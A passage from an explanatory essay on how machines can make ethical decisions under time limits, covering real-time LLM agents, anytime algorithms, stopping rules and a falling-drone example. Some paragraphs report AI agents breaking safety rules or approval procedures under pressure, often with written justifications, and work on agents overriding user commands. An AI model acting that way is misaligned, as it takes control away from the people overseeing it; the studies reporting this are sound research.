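| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

R1 scored very well when the game was slow and almost nothing when it was fast. In one game of Snake, it correctly worked out that the nearest apple was a trap, but by then the snake had moved on and hit a wall while following a plan that was right for an earlier state of the game. V3 always moved in time, but its average score fell from 0.89 in easy games to 0.15 in hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

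The researchers also cut R1 off at 4,000 tokens so that it could move at every step. It scored 0.01, mostly because it produced no usable move. That is much worse than the gradual decline Wu and colleagues saw. An ethical analysis cut short could resemble a half-solved equation, which may contain most of the answer, or a half-finished plan for crossing a road, which may contain no move at all.

V3 alone did slightly better than AgileThinker in the easy versions of Freeway and Snake, and R1 alone did better in Snake when it had plenty of time. The best amount of time for the fast model also varied, from about 2,000 tokens in two of the games to 5,000 in Freeway, so a designer has to tune it for each environment. These games are in "real time" only in a relative sense. AgileThinker kept its lead when the researchers used an actual clock, but each step of the game lasted six minutes.

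### Training against the clock

AgileThinker changes how a system uses its models without changing the models themselves. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a model to handle time. In the synchronous loop they describe, the agent observes the world, reasons for as long as it likes and acts, and only then does the world change. In a real-time loop, the world changes after a fixed number of tokens, and an agent that has not chosen an action by then does nothing that turn. Most training uses the synchronous loop, so a model can learn to reason well without learning that reasoning takes time.

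They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on versions of Snake and of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road. During training, the model plays in the real-time loop and receives each new observation while it is still reasoning, so it can revise its choice before it acts. The game starts slowly, at 1,600 tokens per step, and speeds up every 40 training rounds. To get down to 50 tokens in 640 rounds, each speed-up has to cut the tokens per step by about 20 per cent.

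The researchers added the parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. The table gives the share of the available reward that the model earned in Snake at 200, 100 and 50 tokens per step. The last three columns are for a version of the game that the model was not trained on.

| Training | 200 | 100 | 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
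| Adding real-time practice | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Adding observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adding a gradual speed-up | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time practice in a moving world made the largest difference. Fresh observations helped a lot at 200 tokens per step but much less at higher speeds, perhaps because the model had too few tokens to use them. Since the researchers added the parts in one fixed order, the table does not show how well fresh observations would work without real-time practice, or how well a gradual speed-up would work without fresh observations.

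The model trained in a world that waited while it reasoned lost at least 97 per cent of its reward as the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. The model with all three parts lost 18 per cent on games it had practised and 31 per cent on new ones. Schneider and colleagues also looked at how each model failed in a new version of Frogger. At 50 tokens per step, the model from the waiting world lost every game because cars hit the frog while it was still reasoning. A model with a strict token limit for every move always acted in time, but bad moves ended 76 per cent of its games. The model with all three parts won 69 per cent of its games.

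AgileThinker did badly in this comparison, earning on average 18 per cent of the reward on new games. The conditions were much harsher than in the earlier study, with steps of at most 400 tokens instead of at least 4,000 and a small model in place of V3 and R1, so the two results are compatible. AgileThinker needs a fast model that can interpret an unfinished plan, and enough time to do so.

Training an ethical reasoner this way would be difficult. The designers have to control how fast the world moves, which they can do in a simulator but not on a street. They also need to score every attempt. A game detects immediately that a car has hit the frog, but someone would have to decide how to score a moral choice, including one made a second too late.

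### Moral choices

A search of recent preprints found no experiment in which a language model had to make a moral choice under a time limit, or in which somebody corrected a fact while the model was reasoning about such a choice. *ABHBench* (2026) tests models on the decisions in the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, where about 70 per cent of the moral decisions have a strict countdown. The benchmark omits the countdowns and pauses the game until the model answers, because most current models cannot decide in the few seconds that players get.

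Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested whether longer reasoning changes moral verdicts by giving 100 scenarios to five commercial and open models, each with its reasoning on and then off or nearly off. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. This suggests that a quick verdict is often the one the model would reach anyway. However, the models reasoned for very different lengths, from an average of 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Many of the scenarios were also familiar from philosophy, such as runaway trolleys, whereas a drone over an unfamiliar town has no textbook case to draw on. Madur did not score the verdicts as right or wrong.

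Lack of time can also be one of the facts of a problem. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a safety rule, such as making a trip by a deadline that only a flight could meet when the rules forbade flying. Sometimes the right response was to refuse. The agents tended to break the rule to finish the task, and models with stronger reasoning did so faster because they wrote justifications for breaking it. The time pressure was part of the scenario and did not cut the agents' reasoning short, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a model under pressure only needs to reason better.

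Other studies change the situation between answers. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) presents models with 3,302 dilemmas that get harder over five steps, and the models' moral preferences shift as the dilemmas progress. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) finds that seeing an opposing moral view moves models much less when that view is far from their own. However, a model may have good reason to resist an opposing opinion but accept a corrected fact.

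The closest thing to a test of interrupted moral reasoning is an experiment in *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026). Its scenarios tempt a model to act against its own moral judgement. In one, a hospital employee can enter a false waiting time to secure a bonus that pays for three jobs. Before choosing, the model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation, using up to 512 tokens in both cases. OLMo-3-7B finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 per cent of the time, but the unfinished reasoning still lowered the probability of the wrongful choice by about 8 percentage points compared with restating. Reasoning limited to 64 tokens had no clear effect on this model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the probability of the wrongful choice by about 20 points, while the 512-token limit, within which that model usually finished, lowered it by 35. Moral reasoning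 that stops early can therefore still help, at least for two small models choosing from a few options.

In a second set of scenarios, Reblitz-Richardson made following a rule conflict with preventing harm. A written approval procedure blocks an action that would protect an absent third party from an imminent loss. The model can follow the procedure, break it openly and prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which will be too late. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the third party in 54 per cent of scenarios when it answered at once, and in 25 per cent after reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson judged ten of the scenarios and chose to protect the third party in nine.

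Some designers would prefer the decision the model reached after more reasoning, since an agent that overrides approval procedures whenever it judges that it should could do great damage when it is wrong. Others would say that the reasoning led the model away from the right act. A longer deadline would have changed what this model did, but whether that change is an improvement depends on when a machine should break a rule.

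## What is an anytime algorithm, and can ethical reasoning be made into one?

An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and tends to improve it the longer it runs. The falling drone had completed four fifths of the classroom procedure when it hit the ground, but still had no landing site. With an anytime algorithm, it would start with somewhere it could land and switch whenever it found a safer site, so it would have a destination whether it was interrupted after 1 second or after 7. Computer scientists have worked on these algorithms since the 1980s, mainly for diagnosis, planning and robot navigation, so nearly all the evidence about how well they perform comes from tasks with no moral content.

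### Where the idea came from

For many problems, a partial answer is useful. A doctor who knows that the chance of pneumonia is between 60 and 90 per cent can often choose a treatment without waiting for the exact figure. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, objected that theoretical computer scientists asked how long an algorithm takes to finish, as though an incomplete answer had no value. He wanted methods whose results lose value gradually as the available time shrinks, and which still reach the best answer when there is time for a complete analysis.

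The term "anytime algorithm" comes from *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988). One of the paper's examples is a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to be right, but the time it has for each object depends on how many arrive together.

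Dean and Boddy distinguished several ways the value of an answer can grow with time. Under "one-shot improvement", the value is zero until the procedure finishes, then jumps to its full amount and stays there. The classroom procedure works this way. Under "diminishing returns", the value rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

Dean and Boddy accepted that a one-shot method works well if the available time hardly varies and the designers have fitted the procedure to it, or if a nearly perfect answer takes much less time than the machine usually has. For example, a drone that always had about 20 seconds could safely use a procedure that took 10. Dean and Boddy thought planning problems of this kind were fairly rare.

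### What designers want from an anytime algorithm

Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, listed seven desirable properties.

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Measurable quality | Someone can determine precisely how good an answer is |
| Recognisable quality | The program itself can determine this quickly while running |
| Monotonicity | Answers do not get worse with more time |
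| Consistency | Quality depends reliably on running time and on the quality of the input |
| Diminishing returns | The largest improvements come early |
| Interruptibility | A user can stop the program at any moment and get an answer |
| Preemptability | A user can pause the program and resume it at little cost |

Quality can be measurable without being recognisable. After a crash, an engineer with a week to spare might calculate that the safest site in town carried 0.03 expected injuries and the drone's choice carried 0.05. The drone could not have calculated this difference in flight, because it had not found the safest site. Recognisable quality also makes monotonicity easy to achieve, because the program can keep the best answer it has found so far. A program that cannot determine which of two answers is better may replace a good one with a bad one.

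To decide how long to run an algorithm, designers need its performance profile, a curve or table showing the expected quality of its answer after each amount of running time. They usually have to measure the profile, which can take a great deal of data. In *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993) generated 380,000 data points for a simulated robot finding its way around one floor of a university building, even though the robot had only 664 possible combinations of position and direction.

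Programs that reason from stored knowledge, as explicit ethical reasoners do, may be harder to profile. Mouaddib and Zilberstein (1995) write in *Knowledge-Based Anytime Computation* that earlier attempts to make such programs into anytime algorithms had not produced consistent, predictable improvement. They proposed arranging the reasoning in a hierarchy of units so that quality would rise gradually and predictably.

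Profiles also help a machine divide its time between problems. Suppose the drone has to choose a landing site and also work out whom to warn. If another tenth of a second on the site would prevent 0.002 expected injuries, and the same time on the warning would prevent 0.003, it should work on the warning next. Dean and Boddy showed that repeating this comparison gives a nearly optimal schedule when every problem has diminishing returns and the slices of time are short enough. However, they assumed that the responses to different problems do not affect one another, which isn't true for the drone because whom it should warn depends on where it lands.

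### From a fixed time limit to an answer at any moment

A contract algorithm must know its time limit before it starts. It fits its work to that limit and may return nothing useful if it is stopped early. An interruptible algorithm can give its current answer at any moment, but *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) points out that contract algorithms are typically easier to design and maintain.

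In 1991 Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The machine runs the contract algorithm with a limit of 1 second, then runs it again from scratch with limits of 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on. If interrupted, the machine uses the answer from its longest completed run.

| Time limit of run | Run finishes at | Answer remains in use until | Time elapsed by then, divided by length of run |
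|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1 s | 3 s | 3 |
| 2 s | 3 s | 7 s | 3.5 |
| 4 s | 7 s | 15 s | 3.75 |
| 8 s | 15 s | 31 s | 3.875 |

The worst time for an interruption is just before a run finishes. A drone interrupted just before second 15 has to use the answer from its 4-second run. If it had known the deadline, it could have spent nearly 15 seconds on a single run, about 3.75 times as long. This ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer but never reaches it.

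Doubling is the best choice. If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the worst factor approaches

*b*² / (*b* − 1)

which is 4 for *b* = 2 and 4.5 for both *b* = 1.5 and *b* = 3. Researchers later proved that no other schedule does better on a single problem with a single processor. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve a factor of 4, under very mild assumptions. None of this helps before the first run finishes, so the machine also needs a first answer that takes no computation.

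The factor applies to computing time, and the loss in quality may be larger or smaller. Suppose a 2-second run finds a site with 0.08 expected injuries and a 6-second run finds one with 0.04. A drone interrupted just before the 7-second mark has only the 2-second answer, though it could have completed the 6-second run if it had known the deadline. Not knowing the deadline has therefore doubled the expected injuries.

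A falling drone can do better because it can forecast its deadline from its height and speed. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how much a forecast helps. If the drone expects to land after 8 seconds, it can start with very short runs, then schedule runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds to finish at seconds 2, 4 and 8. If the forecast is right, its longest finished run lasts half the available time, so it loses a factor of 2. No schedule can improve on this factor while also guaranteeing a factor of at most 4 when the forecast is wrong.

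This schedule is fragile. If the drone lands after 7.99 seconds, the 4-second run is unfinished and the factor is back to nearly 4. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every schedule with both guarantees has this weakness. A designer could accept a slightly worse factor and aim to finish at second 7. The last run would then take 3.5 seconds, and the factor would be about 2.3 if the drone landed on time at second 8. The designer could instead forecast a range of landing times with a probability for each. A schedule with the same worst-case guarantee can then keep the ratio of the average available time to the average length of the completed run to about 2.77, whatever the probabilities.

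### Exact answers, quick answers and random ones

In *Some Experiments with Real-time Decision Algorithms*, D'Ambrosio and Burgess (1996) tested whether partial reasoning works better than complete reasoning when conditions can change before the reasoning is finished. Their simulated agent maintained an electronic circuit with four components called gates. The circuit kept running while the agent reasoned, and each gate had a 0.3 per cent chance of failing at every time step. The agent could test a point in the circuit for 1 unit of cost, replace a gate for 3, or wait. Every time step with a broken gate cost another unit.

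They compared an exact method, a random choice of action and several anytime methods. The anytime method that did best first ignored all but the most likely possibilities and solved the simplified problem exactly. It then added less likely possibilities and solved the problem again. The table gives the average cost per failure for different amounts of computing time.

| Computing time per time step | Random choice | Exact method | Search-based anytime method | Best anytime method |
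|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 70.8 | 74 | 27.7 | 21.3 |
| 8 s | 70.8 | 37 | 19.75 | 18.5 |
| 32 s | 70.8 | 23 | 18 | 14.8 |
| 128 s | 70.8 | 18 | 18.8 | 14.1 |

When the agent had the least time, exact reasoning cost slightly more than acting at random, because faults kept adding costs while the agent calculated. The best anytime method cost less than a third as much as exact reasoning. The differences at the bottom of the table are less reliable, since each figure averages only two or three runs.

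The anytime figures are also somewhat flattering, because for each speed D'Ambrosio and Burgess reported the result with the best amount of computation, which they identified afterwards. At 2 seconds per time step, the best method needed only two steps of refinement. With 128 steps, its cost was 175.1, far higher than that of acting at random. An anytime algorithm therefore helps only if something stops it at a suitable time.

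D'Ambrosio and Burgess describe the repair task as relatively benign, because no single mistake is very serious. They also tried the winning method on identifying an approaching aircraft. Looking five decisions ahead took 113 seconds in the only run they list. A method that steadily improves its answer doesn't help in an emergency if its first answer takes that long.

### When should the machine stop?

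Let *h*(*t*) be the expected number of injuries at the best site the drone has found after *t* seconds, and let *c* be the expected injuries that each second of delay adds, for instance because people on the ground have less warning. The expected total if the drone stops at time *t* is

*h*(*t*) + *ct*

Searching for another *d* seconds is worthwhile if it makes this total smaller, which happens when

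*h*(*t*) − *h*(*t* + *d*) > *cd*

The left side is the expected improvement and the right side is the expected harm from delay. In this example, each second of delay adds 0.01 expected injuries.

| Time spent searching | Expected injuries at best site found | Added by delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 s | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 s | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 6 s | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

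The drone should stop searching at 4 seconds. In two more seconds it would probably find a safer site, but the gain of 0.01 is smaller than the 0.02 that the delay adds. Stopping at 4 seconds also leaves time for a 3-second flight within the original 8-second window, while stopping at 6 would not.

The drone should stop deliberating sooner when the penalty for delay is higher. At a penalty of 0.02 per second, the totals are 0.20, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16, so it should stop after 2 seconds, when the total is lowest. Above 0.06 per second, it should fly to the first site immediately.

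Horvitz described the same pattern with an automated system caring for a patient in intensive care. To decide on a costly treatment, the system needs to estimate the probability of a certain condition. The estimate gets more precise with time, but the patient is gasping for breath. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. An estimate worth 70 that arrives when the factor is 0.9 has a net value of 63, more than the 54 for an estimate worth 90 that arrives when the factor is 0.6. If the patient deteriorates, a cruder method that improves faster at the start becomes the better choice. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored rule that needs almost no computation may be best. Horvitz illustrated this with sketched curves and no patient data.

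The rule can fail if the machine looks only one step ahead. Suppose the first 2 seconds of a search reduce expected injuries from 0.20 to 0.19, and the next 2 reduce them to 0.05. If each second of delay adds 0.01 expected injuries, the first 2 seconds add more than they remove, so the drone never starts, although searching for 4 seconds would reduce the total to 0.09. This can't happen with diminishing returns. A classroom procedure is the opposite extreme because all its value comes at the end, so a drone that judged it one stage at a time would never begin. The drone can avoid the mistake by comparing every possible stopping time in its performance profile.

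A profile is also an average over past cases. After 1 second, this drone might already have found an empty field with 0.01 expected injuries, and two more seconds of searching would then add more risk than they could remove. Dean and colleagues found that to predict their robot's improvement well, they needed the estimated value of its current plan as well as the amount it had already explored.

Deciding when to stop takes time too, and so would deciding how long to spend on that decision. Horvitz saw that designers have to end this regress with a fixed limit. For the drone, looking up the decision in a stored table at the end of each round is probably enough, and it takes microseconds.

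### A step-wise procedure in rounds

The classroom procedure completes each stage for every option before the next stage begins. To make it an anytime algorithm, a designer could have the machine get from facts to a decision in a fraction of a second, then repeat the process more thoroughly. The machine would start with an action its designers had already judged permissible, though choosing that action is a problem of its own. It would check the most serious prohibitions early, consider a wider range of effects in later rounds, and read in new facts between rounds.

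For the drone, this might go as follows.

| Time | Work done | What the drone does if interrupted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Loads the stored first action | Holds its course with the siren on |
| 0 to 1 s | Rules out sites where the camera shows people, including the playing field | Flies to the roof, the nearest site left |
| 1 to 2 s | Estimates the risk of injury at the remaining sites | Flies to the car park |
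| 2 to 3 s | Reads new images, finds that a coach has arrived and repeats the earlier checks | Flies to the roof |
| 3 to 4 s | Considers damage to property and who would bear the remaining risks | Flies to the roof |

The steps are nearly the same as in the classroom, but the drone has a usable decision after every round. Because of the coach, it loses one round of work rather than the whole analysis.

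Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues' robot planner works in a similar way. It starts with a simple reflex action for every position the robot could be in, then finds a route and plans carefully for a small set of positions along it. In each round it adds positions the robot might stray into and improves the plan, while the reflexes still cover everything else. In one version, planning and movement run in parallel. At regular intervals the planner sends its latest plan to the part of the program that moves the robot, and receives the robot's current position in return.

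The researchers could not guarantee that each round would improve the plan, but they expected improvement on average, and their experiments supported this. The robot only had to reach a target quickly, so the planner shows that this structure can work in a changing situation, but not that it would suit moral reasoning.

Designers also have to choose what each round covers. *Bounded Conditioning* (1989) divides a probability calculation into smaller problems, so that a program can analyse the most relevant parts first and keep track of the uncertainty left by the rest. A drone could likewise examine the landing area before the surrounding streets. For ethical tests, running time matters as well as relevance. The deontological test that Lindner and colleagues analysed takes one check per action, so it fits easily into an early round, while their utilitarian test could take longer than the emergency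 lasts.

### Is there a scale for moral quality?

The stopping rule requires a numerical estimate of how much the answer is likely to improve. Expected injuries provide one, but some moral choices have no agreed scale. Suppose landing on the roof carries 0.05 expected injuries, all to workers who accepted some risk, and landing in the car park carries 0.04, all to children. Someone who only counts injuries would choose the car park, while someone who thinks it matters whether people accepted a risk might choose the roof. If the search switches its answer from one site to the other, the two will disagree about whether the answer has improved.

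*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) presents a planner that evaluates plans under several moral theories rather than giving each plan a single score. It keeps every undominated plan, meaning that no other plan is at least as good under all the theories and better under at least one. Some theories can have priority over others. In the test case, Hal has lost his insulin and could take Carla's. The theories include one that counts Hal's interests, one that counts Carla's, an absolute ban on stealing, and a ban on stealing without compensation.

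A drone could keep a set of undominated sites in this way, but if interrupted, it would still have to pick one. Its designers could program it to pick at random or to follow one theory, and either choice would need a moral defence.

Strict priorities cause a different problem. If preventing injuries always takes priority over preventing property damage, a drone should never spend a second comparing property damage when that second adds even 0.0001 expected injuries. The last round in the drone's schedule would then be worthwhile only if waiting added no risk of injury or if the round might also reduce injuries. Few people would accept this rule for everyday decisions, in which they trade tiny risks against other goods. A designer who wants the drone to do the same must decide how much property damage is worth how much risk of injury, which again requires a common scale.

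This objection limits the method but does not rule it out. The drone could still have used a rough scale covering only serious injuries to determine that it should stop at 4 seconds. Where the values at stake have no common measure, the machine cannot calculate whether to continue, but it can still keep an answer ready and use a fixed time limit.

### Verdicts from unfinished checks

A route that is 5 per cent too long is nearly as good as the best route, but a single forbidden action makes a whole plan forbidden. Suppose one action in a plan of 20 is forbidden and is equally likely to be anywhere in the list. A machine that stops after checking 15 actions has a 25 per cent chance of missing it and approving the plan, even though one of the five remaining checks would have rejected it.

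This danger remains even when the average result is good. An extra round might reduce expected injuries from 0.08 to 0.05 across all emergencies but, in one emergency in fifty, move the drone from a harmless site to a roof that turns out to be glass, with a nursery below. The performance profile would show only the average improvement. To account for rare disasters, engineers would also have to record the worst results at each time, which would take many more simulations.

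One safeguard is to treat an option as unavailable until it has passed the most serious prohibitions. The drone would keep to its first action until another site had passed them all, so it would never switch to an action it hadn't finished checking. However, this part of the analysis would go back to one-shot improvement. If the checks take 5 seconds and the drone has 4, they contribute nothing. The checks therefore have to be few and quick, and the first action has to be good enough to rely on if no replacement is ready in time.

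Another safeguard is to begin with an action the machine can undo. A drone can start flying towards the car park before it has finished checking it, as long as it completes the checks before it descends too far to reach anywhere else. This gives it more time to reason without delaying its first movement, but does not help a car that has to swerve at once.

A machine can still be at fault if it refuses to act on unfinished moral reasoning. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose a trajectory. If its algorithm deliberates for too long, the result is the worst of three outcomes, in the paper's view. The paper concludes that a machine has to be reasonably fast to count as moral, since one that almost always deliberates too long ends up doing nothing.

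### Whose interests come first?

An interrupted machine does not reach the considerations it left until last. If half of all emergencies end within 3 seconds, a consideration that the machine first takes up after 3 seconds has no influence in half of them. Under the drone's schedule, the interests of the people who own the roof affect the decision only in slow emergencies. The order of the rounds therefore gives those interests less weight, although nobody decided that they should count for less.

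Engineers can set this order by accident when they put the fastest computations first. Cameras detect people quickly, so a program naturally starts with the people it can see. It takes longer to infer that a family is asleep under the roof, perhaps from the time of day and the type of building. If an engineer left that slower inference for a later round, the drone would regularly expose people indoors to more risk in the emergencies that gave it the least time to decide.

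Horvitz suggested that experts rate the connections in a medical model by importance beforehand, so that a program could include the most important ones first. Doctors can often test such ratings against patients' outcomes, but outcomes don't determine which moral considerations should have come first.

Every method with limited time has to leave something out, so anytime algorithms are not alone in depending on the order of their checks. The classroom procedure has an order too, and if time runs out before it finishes, nobody's interests affect what the drone does. Writing the rounds down at least lets a regulator, or the people living under the flight path, see what the drone would ignore in a 2-second emergency and object to it.

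### An interruption brings no new facts

An interruption stops the algorithm without giving it new information, such as that a coach has arrived. D'Ambrosio and Burgess's agent ignored all new input from when it began to reason until it had carried out its chosen action. Its anytime methods did well partly because they kept these periods short.

Russell and Zilberstein's doubling schedule can worsen the problem of stale facts. Each run starts from scratch and can use fresh facts, but those facts are old by the time a longer run finishes. The 2-second run begins at second 1, and its answer stays in use until second 7, so the drone may act on facts that are 6 seconds old.

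The drone can limit this problem by working in short rounds and reading new facts between them. At 0.3 relevant changes per second, only 5 per cent of 10-second analyses end with their facts unchanged, compared with 74 per cent of 1-second rounds, since exp(−0.3) = 0.74. If the rounds are very short, however, the drone spends a larger share of its time reading images and repeating checks.

New facts can also undo improvements the machine has already made. A performance profile assumes that the problem stays the same, so that the best answer so far remains the best. When the coach pulled in, the drone's stored risk estimate for the car park became too low, and choosing the site with the lowest recorded risk would still have sent it there. The drone had to recalculate every score that depended on the changed fact, which requires a record of those dependencies like the one a truth maintenance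 system keeps. It also had to reconsider when to stop, because a drone that had reached the flat part of its profile may now have a lot to gain from another round.

A system may not stop reasoning as soon as it is interrupted. Wu and colleagues' language models, for example, sometimes kept reasoning inside the answer. Engineers therefore have to test how long a system takes to give a usable answer after the signal to stop.

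### Mabaso's case for bounded moral machines

Bongani Mabaso has argued that moral machines should be designed for limited resources from the start, because they have limited time, information and computing power, like any other machine that makes decisions. Mabaso therefore treats computational morality as a special, if complex, case of computational rationality, the study of how to make the best decisions with the resources available. Techniques from that field should therefore also help with moral decisions. The aim would be a "bounded-optimal artificial moral agent", an extension of the standard that Russell and Subramanian proposed for machines in general.

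Mabaso sketches a design in which an "ethical meta-reasoner" supervises the rest of the system. It assesses the situation, selects an ethical framework or combines several, and decides which programs to run. In a later, fuller version, it also chooses how long to deliberate. The machine can explain its decisions to people, who can change the standard by which it judges its performance.

Mabaso expects such a machine to handle some moral decisions but not all, and to do best in narrow settings with plenty of information, such as self-driving cars and healthcare robots. Mabaso grants that some philosophers and scientists will reject the idea because the stakes are so high, but replies that researchers have to start somewhere.

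The argument is convincing about constraints, because a machine does not get extra time for moral problems, and a standard of conduct that no machine could meet in the time available is little help to an engineer. It is less convincing about techniques. Stopping rules and performance profiles were made for problems in which someone can score the answers. Whether ethical answers can be scored depends on which ethical framework the machine uses and how it represents moral values internally, and Mabaso deliberately leaves both open.

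Suppose the meta-reasoner runs a quick check of duties when it has 2 seconds and a full comparison of consequences when it has 20. When the two methods give different results, the machine would classify the same act as wrong in a short emergency and right in a longer one, which raises a question that ordinary planning programs do not. A consequentialist could accept this, because the quick check may be the best available way to estimate in 2 seconds what does the most good. Someone who believes that duties hold whatever the consequences would not accept the machine setting them aside once it has more time.

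### Has anyone built one?

Brief searches of preprints and the web found no explicit ethical reasoner that its builders describe as an anytime algorithm. The searches may have missed systems described in other words. Several well-known reasoners do have some of the necessary parts.

The first Bristol consequence engine comes fairly close to being an anytime algorithm. It produced a new decision every half second from fresh information, so robot A always had an action to take. But it ran the same kind of simulation each time, so an extra 5 seconds gave it ten more analyses of equal depth rather than a better one. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that the Bristol researchers were trying to let the later version's ethical layer request more options when none of the existing ones was ethical enough. If the robot kept its best option while it waited for others, this would let it improve its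 decision in rounds.

The planner in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* searches step by step but extracts its plans only after it has found the set of undominated results. Its test problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the running time tended to grow with the number of moral considerations. Absolute prohibitions were easy to process because they are simple, which gives some support for checking them early.

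*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) addresses the related problem of agents that may modify or override a user's command on moral grounds. It makes moral reasoning part of the agent's ongoing planning and acting, so that moral considerations can affect a task already under way. It describes as "an open challenge" the combination of these considerations with real-time action, human instructions and incomplete knowledge.

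As far as these searches show, nobody has published a performance profile for an ethical reasoner either. To draw one, researchers would have to interrupt the same reasoner at many times, in many emergencies, and have someone judge each answer. Dean and colleagues needed 380,000 data points for a robot in a corridor, but a computer could score them all.

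## Can the ethical analysis be done in advance?

The drone's anytime schedule began with an action that its designers had already judged permissible. They could do much more of the analysis before take-off. If the route passes 40 possible landing sites, and the people likely to be at each one depend on the hour and on whether it is a school day, there are 40 × 24 × 2 = 1,920 cases. At one minute each, a computer could analyse them all in 32 hours. In an emergency, the drone would look up the ranking of landing sites for its position and the time of day, then check only whether its camera shows people at the best site.

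Doing the ethical analysis in advance moves the slow part of the step-wise procedure back to an office, the setting the procedure was written for. Engineers, lawyers and people who live under the flight path can then debate it for months. But the designers have to guess what the facts will be, and they can't list every case, because the number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no fact they include. They therefore store general rules, or build a model that a computer can use to work out what to do.

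Some researchers favour this division of labour for reasons unrelated to speed. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them and so cannot deliberate about right and wrong. In their view, people should do the moral reasoning during design by identifying the features that matter morally, such as whether someone is a passenger or a child on foot. The case for early analysis doesn't depend on this view, since a machine that did understand could still run out of time.

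### A veto before firing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed drones. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Before a mission, people write constraints in logical form. Constraints based on the laws of war go into a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Those based on the mission's rules go into a short-term store.

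When the software proposes an attack, the governor turns the sensor data into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It blocks the attack if any prohibition applies, or if no rule requires the attack. Otherwise it searches for the weapon and release position that should do the least collateral damage. A table prepared beforehand sets the acceptable damage for each of five levels of military necessity. At level 2, for example, the table allows no more than low collateral damage.

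The researchers tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed. The weapon data and the table's limits were hypothetical, and the researchers assumed that the drone could identify targets accurately. They gave no timings, so the scenarios show that the logic works but not how quickly it runs.

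A veto suits weapons because a drone can usually hold its fire. It is less suited to a falling drone, which has to come down somewhere. A governor also evaluates only the next action, so it may approve one that leaves no good options afterward. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot had a similar limitation, because it did not evaluate the option of making two rescues in order of urgency.

### Planning under an ethical constraint

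Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, constrain whole sequences of actions. They start from a Markov decision process, a standard planning model that lists the possible situations (called states), the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. From this, a program computes a policy, which gives an action for every state. An ordinary planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. Theirs solves

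maximise *V*(π) subject to *ρ*(π)

where *V*(π) is the expected reward of policy π and *ρ*(π) is a moral principle that the policy must satisfy. Because the principle is separate from the reward, a faster journey cannot compensate for breaking it. The computer can do all this before a car sets off, and the car then only has to look up the action for its current state. Stenseke and Balkenius's stored rules save time in the same way, but their program had to try harmful actions to learn which were best, whereas this planner works from a model.

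Svegliato and colleagues wrote three simplified versions of *ρ*. The first, based on divine command theory, rules out any action that might lead to a forbidden state. The second limits the total expected penalty for neglecting duties. The third, based on virtue ethics, permits only actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

The planner was tested on three journeys through a simulated city. The table gives the "price of morality", the largest loss of expected reward compared with a car that has no moral principle. Rewards reflected driving time, so the loss is roughly the extra time the journey takes.

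| Principle | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also slow down where there are many pedestrians | 21% | 22% | 28% |
| Fulfil duties, with a generous tolerance | 8% | 7% | 19% |
| Imitate a cautious driver who also avoids highways and crowded places | 41% | 94% | 30% |

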